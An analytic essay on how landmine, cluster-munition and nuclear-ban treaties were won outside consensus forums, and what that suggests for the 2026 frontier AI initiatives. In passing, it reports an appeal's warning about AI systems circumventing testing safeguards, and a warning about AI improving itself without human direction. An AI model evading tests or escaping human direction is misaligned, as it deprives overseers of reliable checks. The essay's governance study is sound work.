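In November 2006, the CCW's members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway announced that it would hold its own conference, and 46 of the 49 governments that came to Oslo in February 2007 promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Further meetings took place in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. Only states that had supported a declaration issued in Wellington could vote at the last conference, in Dublin, where 107 states adopted the text on 30 May 2008. States began signing the treaty that December, and it entered into force in 2010.

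The first declaration called for a ban on cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This attracted governments that hoped to keep their newer models, and they spent much of the next year arguing about which weapons the phrase covered. Several wanted to exempt any weapon with a low failure rate, but a weapon can fail much more often in war than on a test range. The makers of the M85, a submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, claimed a failure rate below 1 per cent. Researchers who studied the remains of Israeli strikes on southern Lebanon in 2006 estimated the rate at about 10 per cent.

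The negotiators therefore based the definition on the weapon's effects. It covers every conventional weapon that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, except designs that avoid both indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. To be exempt, a weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each one must weigh more than four kilograms, detect and engage a single target, and be able to both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. A government that wants an exemption has to show that its weapon meets all these conditions.

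The 2011 CCW draft is unusually good evidence of what a consensus forum would have produced. It would have let states keep newer weapons as long as they had one safeguard, and even that text failed. The comparison is imperfect because the states that wanted the strictest rules already had their own treaty. Still, it is hard to imagine the United States or Russia accepting the Dublin definition.

The Dublin conference also strengthened the duty to help victims. Each party must provide medical care, rehabilitation and support to victims in areas under its control, and the treaty counts affected families and communities as victims. Like the mine ban, it prohibits reservations. Moving to another forum removed the American veto, and the United States stayed away from Dublin. But its military allies attended and wanted to keep fighting alongside American forces, so Article 21 allows members to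 take part in joint operations with armies that use cluster munitions.

### The route to the nuclear ban

States pursued the nuclear ban differently, through the UN General Assembly. The Conference on Disarmament had not negotiated anything since 1996. Norway hosted a conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013, and Mexico and Austria hosted two more in 2014. At these meetings, which had no mandate to negotiate, doctors, relief workers and scientists described what a detonation would do and explained why no aid agency could cope with it.

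At the end of the third conference, Austria issued a pledge that more than 100 states eventually endorsed. According to Docherty and colleagues, it committed them to efforts to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons". The pledge worked rather like the Brussels Declaration in that it showed how many states supported a ban and committed them publicly, but it did not determine who could vote later.

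The General Assembly then set up a working group, open to every UN member, which met in Geneva during 2016. It used the Assembly's rules, so it could make decisions by vote. In August, many states were ready to accept the chair's report without a vote, but Australia, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, insisted on one and lost by 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions. The report recommended a negotiating conference in 2017, and the General Assembly approved the mandate in December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

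This mandate was for a treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons, so the delegates who met in New York did not have to debate whether to write one. They finished on 7 July 2017. With a veto, the nuclear-armed states would have blocked nearly all of the main clauses. The treaty bans possession as well as use, allows no reservations, and requires help for people harmed by nuclear use or testing. Beatrice Fihn told the Harvard conference that, unlike earlier conventions, it also explicitly required states to clean up contaminated environments.

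General Assembly conferences are open to opponents as well as supporters. In 2017 the opponents chose to boycott the talks, so the supporters did not need a way to keep them out. A host that used this route for another treaty could not count on opponents staying away.

### Recruiting states before leaving

Campaigners worked hard in the CCW before they left it, although they knew one state could block a ban. In World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, Charli Carpenter explains that NGOs use such a forum more to recruit like-minded states than to persuade those with an interest in blocking a ban. NGOs can't host a treaty conference themselves, so they need friendly governments, and the diplomats who work on these weapons already meet in the CCW. Campaigners learn the opposing arguments there and get to know the delegates. If the talks fail, supporters can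 blame the governments that blocked them.

This fits the first two cases well. The states that wanted a landmine ban were ready to meet in Ottawa because they had formed a group around the CCW review. About 25 states called for a cluster munition treaty at the 2006 CCW review conference.

Carpenter points out that both campaigns left after one failed conference. The campaign against autonomous weapons had already stayed through two, and Carpenter predicted that the next talks would take place outside Geneva, but they were still there in November 2026. Carpenter had also said that a parallel process on these weapons needed a government willing to lead and fund it. None had taken that role, so deadlock may create an opportunity for a parallel process but does not guarantee a host.

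### Objections and replies

The main objection is that a parallel process leaves out the states whose weapons matter most. During the Ottawa talks, Australia warned that the treaty might become a "permanent partial solution". Supporters answered that few treaties on the laws of war began with every major power. Two leading powers voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, and some states took decades to join the 1925 protocol against poison gas. Maslen and Herby argue that the vast majority of states still observed these rules. Whether the same happened with mines and cluster munitions depends on how states behaved after adoption, however strong the treaty texts were.

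Critics also complain that parallel processes split the law. Since 1997 there have been two definitions of an anti-personnel mine, and a state's duties depend on which treaty it has joined. Maslen and Herby reply that the CCW rules still set a useful minimum for armies that use mines, and that they cover anti-vehicle mines, which the ban does not. This is persuasive when the weaker treaty came first. But in 2011, when governments proposed a weaker treaty on cluster munitions after the ban was already in place, the ban's supporters opposed having two standards.

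There is little evidence for a third complaint, that separate talks drain older forums of attention and staff. The CCW's members agreed on the unexploded ordnance protocol six years after the mine ban, and they began negotiating on cluster munitions only once Norway's talks were under way. Critics of the nuclear ban feared it would harm the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. But the treaty's review conferences failed in 2015, before the ban existed, and in 2022, when Russia objected to wording connected with its invasion of Ukraine. Small foreign ministries do have few disarmament diplomats, and every additional process takes some of their time.

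### The forums open to frontier AI

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Governments now have several places to discuss AI, but few where they could write binding rules.

| Forum | Could it adopt binding rules? | Could one state block it? |
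|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | Probably, if it seeks an agreed text, but not a summary by the chairs |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | No, it assesses evidence | No |
| G20 | No, its declarations are political | Yes, because it works by consensus |
| AI summits | No | No, but any state can refuse to sign |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, for states that ratify | Not its adoption, but any party can block an amendment |
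| UN Security Council | Yes, for all UN members | Yes, if it is one of the five permanent members |
| UN General Assembly | Not directly, but it can call a treaty conference | No |

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue through resolution 79/325 (United Nations, 2026). Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026) quotes its mandate, which is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary.

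According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two of that summary's four "areas of emerging convergence" were AI's promise for sustainable development and the unequal distribution of computing power, data and skills, rather than frontier AI risk. The second session will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, where new chairs are supposed to seek common understandings on priorities. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives the Dialogue legitimacy but makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator. For campaigners, the Dialogue may be most useful as a place to find allies, the use Carpenter describes for the CCW.

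The Scientific Panel could supply the evidence. The General Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over American opposition. When its preliminary report appeared in July, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (Xinhua, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation (2026), in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, suggests using the Panel's findings to structure the next Dialogue. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, cautions in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that such a body loses authority unless it balances scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

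The Security Council has much more legal power. In 2004 it required every state to take measures to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. On 23 September 2026 France convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. But the United States has a veto there, and the White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned at the meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

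A narrow rule might still pass. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei proposed at the same meeting that countries begin with agreements everyone can support, such as a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons. That prohibition resembles the blinding laser protocol, which passed by consensus because it required the leading armies to give up little. A campaign for such a rule wouldn't need a parallel process, but a campaign to prohibit superintelligence probably would, as long as the American position stays the same.

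The G20 and the AI summits are weaker still, because neither can bind anyone. The G20 includes the United States and China, so it could at least produce a joint promise that both accept, and the United Kingdom will hold its presidency in 2027. Governments can also make non-binding promises with companies. In the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026, Finland, other governments, researchers and several large AI companies promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another of serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that China is building support for a new World AI Cooperation Organization.

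In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a binding treaty on AI. The treaty is open to countries outside Europe, several of which helped write it. One of them, the United States, persuaded the other negotiators early on to move the drafting into a group that NGOs could not attend. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security, largely exempts research and development, and lets each party choose how to apply its principles to private companies. Most of what a frontier developer does before releasing a model therefore falls outside it. The treaty can be amended, but an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it.

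That leaves the General Assembly, which could call a treaty conference as it did in 2016. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye asked for a UN convention on AI in September, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology in the same debate, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026). Under the Assembly's rules, the United States could vote against a conference and refuse to attend, but it could not prevent one.

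### What a parallel process on frontier AI would need

A host would first need a reason to leave the existing forums. By the spring of 1997, landmine negotiators could point out that the CCW had produced a weak text and that the Conference on Disarmament could not start negotiations. No forum has had a mandate to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI, so no government has yet had to block one in public. The American speeches come close to blocking one, but a cautious foreign ministry can still argue that it should wait for the second Global Dialogue.

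Norway and Britain are possible hosts for treaty talks, though neither has offered. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the September appeal that Finland and Norway led, warns of AI systems that have circumvented testing safeguards. The leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Norway hosted decisive meetings on both mines and cluster munitions. It will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*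 (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) supports a leading role for Britain among middle powers.

The September appeal could become the basis for a declaration like the one in Brussels, but that declaration would have to commit each signatory to negotiate specific rules by a specific date. Negotiators would also need a draft text. Austria circulated one within weeks of the first Ottawa conference. Researchers have published complete draft agreements on superintelligence, but no government is publicly known to have circulated one.

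A deadline also needs a government to sponsor it. The red-lines call of September 2025 asked governments to reach an agreement within about fifteen months, slightly longer than the Ottawa Process took. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* describes the call as facing "an uphill battle". NGOs can only ask governments to meet a deadline, whereas Axworthy could announce a signing ceremony in his own capital, with about 50 states already committed to a ban.

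The choice between the General Assembly and a separate conference would affect the treaty's content. In the Assembly, a two-thirds majority would have to include many developing countries, whose governments often care more about gaining access to AI than about slowing it down. Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI in September but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Supporters of strict limits might have to offer technology or computing power in return for votes. A separate conference could restrict voting to governments that had already accepted the limits, but it would start with fewer governments. Neither the United States nor China joined the September appeal (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026).

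Negotiators would also have to decide which states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. In 1996 India blocked a nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty required ratification by 44 named countries, including India, and it has never entered into force. If an AI treaty required ratification by the United States and China, each would regain a veto. A treaty that required only a set number of ratifications from any countries, as the mine ban did, could take effect even if most frontier developers were in countries that had not joined.

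## Partnerships with like-minded governments

NGOs need governments to invite foreign ministers to a treaty conference and to vote on the text. Canada invited them for the landmine treaty and Norway for the cluster munitions treaty, and both governments relied on NGO coalitions for work their own diplomats could not do. In a 2010 article in the journal *Global Policy*, Matthew Bolton and Thomas Nash call this a partnership between NGOs and middle powers, meaning states that cannot impose rules on the world but have money, skilled diplomats and a good reputation. They argue that such a partnership can produce a treaty even when great powers oppose it. Nash coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, so he is partly describing his own work.

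### What each side supplies

About a dozen governments, including Austria, Canada, Mexico, Norway and South Africa, formed the core group on landmines and shared the drafting, hosting and chairing. The core group on cluster munitions had seven members: Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. Five of them each hosted one of the main conferences. Hosting gives a government a lot of control, because the host usually drafts the opening declaration, proposes the rules of procedure and supplies the chair, who decides when to stop taking amendments.

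Norway and other supporters also paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend. Many of these countries wanted a strict treaty, some because they still had unexploded submunitions in their fields, and they made up much of the majority in Dublin. Nearly 40 African governments had met in Zambia seven weeks earlier, and almost all endorsed a total ban.

Coalitions brought expertise to these partnerships. The Norwegian military's research institute, the charity Norwegian People's Aid and a British bomb disposal consultant jointly studied how often M85 submunitions had failed in Lebanon. Opponents would have found a study by the charity alone easier to dismiss. Coalitions also told governments where other governments stood, as NGOs did with their tallies at Rome.

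Campaigners can press a government from inside its own country, which a foreign ambassador can hardly do without causing a diplomatic dispute. Britain went to the Dublin conference on cluster munitions hoping to keep two types, including its version of the M85. British NGOs had been lobbying MPs and newspapers for months, and several retired commanders called for a ban in a letter to The Times. Two days before the conference adopted the treaty, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up both types.

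Survivors gave the process a legitimacy that diplomats could not. Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who had lost his arms and legs to a cluster submunition, became one of the coalition's spokespeople. His presence must have made it harder for delegates to call a failure rate acceptable.

### The like-minded group at Rome

About 60 states belonged to the like-minded group on the International Criminal Court by the time the Rome conference opened in 1998. Canada had chaired it during the preparatory talks. The group was much larger and looser than a core group, and its members agreed on only a few positions, mainly an independent prosecutor, automatic jurisdiction over the gravest crimes and no Security Council veto over cases. After its change of government in 1997, Britain became the only permanent member of the Council to join. The group gave NGOs about 60 delegations that were likely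 to listen to them, and the NGO coalition shared its meeting notes with the governments.

Members of the group also chaired many of the negotiations. This helped the NGOs at first, but a chair has to find a text that opponents can accept. Philippe Kirsch did so with the jurisdiction clause that the NGOs condemned.

Landmine campaigners similarly worried in September 1997 that Canada, their main partner, would trade away the total ban. In the last days of the Oslo conference, Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, spoke repeatedly by telephone with President Clinton, looking for terms that the United States could accept. The calls produced no agreement, but eleven years later American allies did get a concession on cluster munitions.

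### Article 21

The concession concerned interoperability, the ability of allied forces to fight together. Article 1 of the cluster munitions treaty forbids members to "assist" anyone in using the weapons. A Canadian or British officer in an American-led headquarters might help plan a mission in which American aircraft dropped cluster munitions, and several governments feared that a court at home could then convict the officer.

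At the Wellington meeting in February 2008, a group made up mostly of American allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan, demanded a clause to prevent this. They called themselves the like-minded group, but many of their shared proposals would have loosened the draft. The organisers left the draft unchanged and sent the group's proposals to Dublin in a separate compendium.

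The United States did not attend the Dublin talks but lobbied hard. Stephen Mull, a State Department official, told reporters in May that the draft treaty could stop American warships from joining treaty members in disaster relief. The Cluster Munition Coalition answered that the mine ban already prohibited assistance in the same way, and that countries in that treaty had fought beside American troops in Afghanistan for years without a prosecution. The coalition wanted no clause on joint operations, or at most one confirming that merely taking part in them was legal.

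The coalition failed to keep Article 21 out of the cluster munitions treaty. The conference president put the article into a single package with the strict definition of a cluster munition, so delegations that wanted the definition had to accept both. The coalition called the article a stain on the treaty.

The article opens with duties that campaigners liked. Members must urge other states to join, and must make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions. The third paragraph allows members, "notwithstanding" Article 1, to take part in military operations with non-member states that might do things the treaty forbids. The fourth limits this permission.

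| What an officer from a member state might do | Position under Article 21 |
|---|---|
| Serve in a joint operation with an army that might use cluster munitions | Allowed |
| Drop a cluster munition | Forbidden |
| Request cluster munitions when the member state alone controls the choice of weapon | Forbidden |
| Call for an air strike, expecting the ally to choose cluster munitions | Disputed |
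| Refuel or guard an aircraft carrying an ally's cluster munitions | Disputed |

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic argue that the article permits participation but leaves the ban on assistance intact. More than 30 governments, including Ireland and Norway, have said that deliberate assistance remains illegal. This reading fits the treaty's purpose and members' duty to discourage use. But the wording gives the other side a good argument, because "notwithstanding" normally overrides whatever it refers to, and the list of what members still may not do omits assistance.

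Some governments have used this latitude. Australia's 2012 law lets visiting forces store cluster munitions on Australian territory. Canada's 2014 law lets a Canadian commander direct an operation in which allies may use them. An earlier version would also have let Canadian soldiers serving with an allied army use the weapons themselves, but campaigners and opposition politicians got that permission removed. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's delegation in the treaty talks, resigned from the government in 2011 in protest at its plans. By then Canada opposed the campaigners on this point, fourteen years after it had hosted the signing of the mine ban.

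The concession in Article 21 probably helped bring in Britain and Germany, which destroyed about 100 million submunitions between them. It is hard to know whether they would have joined without it. Canada and Britain had accepted the mine ban without such a clause, and protected themselves with declarations when they ratified. But by 2008 they had spent years fighting under American command, and the United States was pressing them much harder than it had over the mine ban.

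### Anderson's criticism

Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor, ran Human Rights Watch's arms division early in the landmine campaign and supported the ban. In 2000 he published a sharp criticism of the partnership behind it in the *European Journal of International Law*. Campaigners and diplomats had described the treaty as a victory for "international civil society". Anderson thought the partners were vouching for each other. NGOs claimed to speak for the people of the world, which made the governments and international bodies that listened to them look democratic. In return, the NGOs got a place at conferences, which made them look representative. But voters could neither elect nor remove them. Anderson saw them mostly as small professional organisations whose staff talked to officials much like themselves.

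A treaty binds only states that join it, generally with their parliaments' approval, so elected governments decide whether to adopt a ban that NGOs propose. This is the usual reply to Anderson, but it does not fully answer him, because campaigners also use a treaty to stigmatise weapons in countries that rejected the treaty. The mine ban may change US policy, for example, even though the senators Americans elected never approved it.

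The trade lawyer Steve Charnovitz has argued that NGOs do not need to represent anybody to deserve a hearing, because their influence depends on persuading officials, who are free to ignore them. On this view, a surgeon who has treated mine victims can inform a negotiation without a mandate, and campaigners went wrong only when they claimed to speak for humanity. Defenders of the NGOs' role can add that leaving landmine policy to defence officials had been no more democratic.

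The funding is harder to defend. Norway helped pay for the Cluster Munition Coalition, whose members then lobbied other governments for a treaty that Norway wanted. The members already believed in the ban, and they criticised Article 21, so Norway had not bought their opinions. But when a government funds one side of a political debate in another country, voters there should at least be able to find out about it.

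### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Jonas Gahr Støre announced the cluster munition talks in 2006 as Norway's foreign minister. Twenty years later, as prime minister, he launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how the group formed. Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on the French islands off Newfoundland. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms. Leaders and their aides told the reporters they thought the United States was reluctant to deal with the risks.

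This was a quick start, but it began with governments, whereas NGOs had worked on the landmine campaign for four years before Canada took over the diplomacy.

In the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September 2026, the leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

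These requests are close to what AI safety groups want, but nearly every one leaves the difficult part undecided. The request for "mandatory" testing is addressed to companies, which cannot bind their competitors, and the leaders do not promise to legislate. States would only "explore" the institution, with no date set for doing so. The capability thresholds have no values, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting.

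Counts of the signatories differ. The official list has 22 names, but two of them are Finnish, the president and the prime minister, and one is Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

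The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives the same total of 22 leaders from 20 countries. Aguirre wrote of 22 countries, apparently counting leaders. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the Commission, which would be correct if another government had joined overnight. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates, and heads of state or government signed for most other countries. Britain, France, India, Japan, the United States and China were missing from the September list. No Latin American country was on it either, although Mexico and Peru had helped to run the cluster munition talks. The Call remains open to other leaders.

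It is not clear that the two sponsors want to slow AI down. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) quotes a Norwegian press release in which Stubb says the options are to compete, cooperate or slow development, and that he prefers to cooperate. In the Finnish release he says "withdraw" instead of slowing development, a difference that may be due to translation. Støre came closer to the campaigners' view, saying that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control.

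A journalist from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, what a call like this changes. He replied, roughly, "You may well ask," and added that governments had little choice but to use every available diplomatic tool when a few companies in a few countries controlled the research frontier.

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' attention and asked them to do more. Aguirre wanted every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm and bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from its market. A week after the launch, the institute's policy director responded to the Call in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). Its full title includes a demand for an immediate limit on recursive self-improvement, a topic the Call does not mention.

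### The Paris Call

Macron brought some of the same governments together with AI companies on 9 November. Six states signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the September appeal. The ten companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed: LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's research group), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French foreign policy institute Ifri.

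The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, outsiders could compare companies' test results far more easily, and campaigners would get some of the evidence they lack.

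The promise on safety standards is weaker. Signatories promise to comply with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with independent evaluation, so a company promises little in a country whose authorities have set no demanding standard. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but that the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

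CeSIA, the French group that helps run the red-lines campaign, said the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc points out that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. AI Safety Connect, CeSIA's partner in the September statement on self-improvement, signed the declaration anyway.

Both choices are defensible, since the signatories may get a say in how the evaluation framework develops and any serious rule will need data from the companies. But Anderson's criticism applies more strongly to Paris than to Ottawa. The governments look as if they are acting, the companies look responsible, and four organisations with no formal claim to represent the public stand in for civil society. Mine manufacturers had no vote on the landmine treaty, but in Paris the firms whose conduct was at issue signed as equals of the states,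 so the text probably could not have included a limit that any of them strongly opposed.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain signed neither appeal. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact in a speech that the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

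A G20 compact could include the United States and China, unlike the September appeal, but the G20 decides by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the text.

Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the weapons campaigns, leading governments often passed national laws first. Belgium banned landmines in 1995, two years before the treaty against them, and cluster munitions in 2006. Such laws showed that a ban was workable and gave negotiators wording to borrow. If Britain waits for the G20, a deadlock there could delay its own rules too.

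### Is this a core group?

The cluster munition campaign is the closest comparison, since Støre helped start both efforts. Its first declaration, from February 2007, is about as short as the Call for Control but much more specific.

| | Cluster munitions, from February 2007 | Frontier AI, by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A binding treaty with named prohibitions | Common standards, and to "explore" an international institution |
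| Deadline | End of 2008 | None in the Call for Control; Britain's G20 presidency covers 2027 |
| Next meetings | Lima, Vienna and Dublin, named in the declaration | None in the Call |
| Governments at the start | 46 | 20, plus the European Commission |
| Money | Donors paid for the coalition and for poorer delegations | The Call asks for wider access to expertise but names no donor or sum |
| Place for NGOs | Named in the declaration's opening sentence | None in the Call; four organisations signed the Paris Call |
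| Host for treaty talks | Norway, then other core group members | No public offer |

The governments working on AI are beginning to divide the work. Norway and Finland wrote a shared text, France brought in the companies, and Britain has a year to chair talks. But no government has publicly offered to host treaty negotiations, and without a host these governments are better described as sympathetic than as a core group.

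That could change quickly, as it did when Lloyd Axworthy offered to host the signing of a mine ban. But Axworthy's supporters already agreed on what they wanted to prohibit. The 20 AI signatories do not, so a minister who invited them to sign a treaty would first have to define what it would ban.

NGOs also have less to offer governments than they did in 1996. A ministry that wants to know about frontier models can ask the companies, as the Security Council and Macron both did, and several governments have their own AI institutes. NGOs can still do things companies will not, such as comparing a draft with earlier promises or criticising a government in front of its voters, but officials have less reason to treat them as indispensable.

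### Investment and American technology

Most members of the landmine core group gave up little of military value, but the governments now calling for control of frontier AI also hope to profit from it. In March 2026, Canada and Norway agreed to explore working together on frontier models with safety built into the design, according to the Norwegian government (2026). They also promised in that statement to reduce bureaucratic burdens on AI adoption and promote investment. Less than three weeks before the September appeal, the Government of the Netherlands (2026) and France said they wanted to "double down" on European development of frontier models and access to them.

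Norway's agreement with Britain has the same mix of aims. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, commits the two governments to explore joint work on computing infrastructure, military AI, model testing and international governance, but it creates no legal obligations.

A government can sincerely want both safety rules and data centres, just as it can regulate an airline it also subsidises. The two goals conflict when a rule would drive away an investment. OpenAI announced large data centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates in 2025, and a strict limit on training or running frontier models might affect facilities like these.

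Dependence on the United States may matter more, since it gives governments reason to avoid a treaty that Washington regards as hostile. Norway has joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI, chips and raw materials. It is meant to bring its members closer on economic security, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Other members include Australia, Finland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all of which signed the September appeal. Nordic Defence Sector reports that in November, Nordic and Baltic ministers complained in a joint statement that their region relied too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services.

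Military dependence on the United States produced Article 21. In talks on a frontier AI treaty, governments whose ministries run on American models would probably want a similar clause, allowing members to keep buying, hosting and using systems developed outside the treaty. If the clause had no conditions, a company could ignore the treaty's limits and keep its customers in every member state. Aguirre's proposal to shut unsafe companies out of national markets would prevent this, but the Call for Control includes no such measure.

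## What a treaty achieves when the leading powers stay out

Campaigners accept treaties without the United States, Russia or China partly because they expect a ban to change what those countries do. They expect members to stop making, buying and selling the weapon and to destroy their stocks, so manufacturers lose customers. Armies outside the treaty then find it harder to store the weapon on an ally's territory or use it beside allied troops. Each use also brings bad publicity, so ministers want better reasons to approve it. In the campaigners' view, some governments that never signed eventually stop exporting the weapon, restrict its use or let their stocks age without replacing them.

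*Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), political scientist Adam Bower's book on the landmine treaty and the International Criminal Court, makes the fullest academic case for this. It argues that once a treaty has enough members, governments judge every state by its standards, including states that stayed out. A state outside the landmine treaty that lays mines has to explain itself to allies that have given them up, and its own officials start to treat mine use as an exception that needs justifying.

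Sceptics doubt that the treaty causes the restraint. In a 1996 article in *International Organization*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that high compliance may only mean that a treaty demands little. A country with friendly neighbours loses almost nothing by giving up mines, and neither does an air force that gives up cluster bombs it has already replaced with guided weapons. On this view, governments give up weapons they no longer need, and will want them back when they feel threatened.

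Both accounts predict falling production and little use in peacetime, but they differ on what happens when a government is frightened and thinks the weapon would help. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put many eastern European governments in that position.

### What the coalitions have counted

The landmine and cluster munition coalitions publish *Landmine Monitor* and *Cluster Munition Monitor* every year. Campaigners do the research, but most of the stockpile figures come from governments' own declarations. The table's figures for mine casualties, users and membership come from ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), which covers the latest edition of *Landmine Monitor*. The figures for mine stocks and producers come from *Landmine Monitor* (2025), and those for cluster munitions come from Mines Action Canada (2026).

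| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty members | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks that members have destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, holding 179 million submunitions |
| Countries outside the treaty that make the weapon or have not ruled it out | 12 in 2025, four of them apparently active | 18, nine with evidence of new production |
| Governments whose forces used it in the latest reporting period | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, and Ukraine, which is a treaty member | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine |
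| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including by other unexploded ordnance | 1,063 |

The destroyed stocks are the strongest evidence for the treaties, because destroyed mines cannot be laid. Most of the more than 50 countries that once made anti-personnel mines have also come off the list of producers, but the 12 that remain include China, India, Pakistan and Russia. There is little evidence that a ban persuades countries outside the treaty to stop production. Of the 18 countries that have stopped making cluster munitions, all but Argentina joined the treaty banning them, according to UN News (2025).

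The open trade in anti-personnel mines had nearly ended before the treaty existed. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, and other governments followed over the next few years. The treaty therefore didn't cause this decline, though early campaigning may deserve credit for it.

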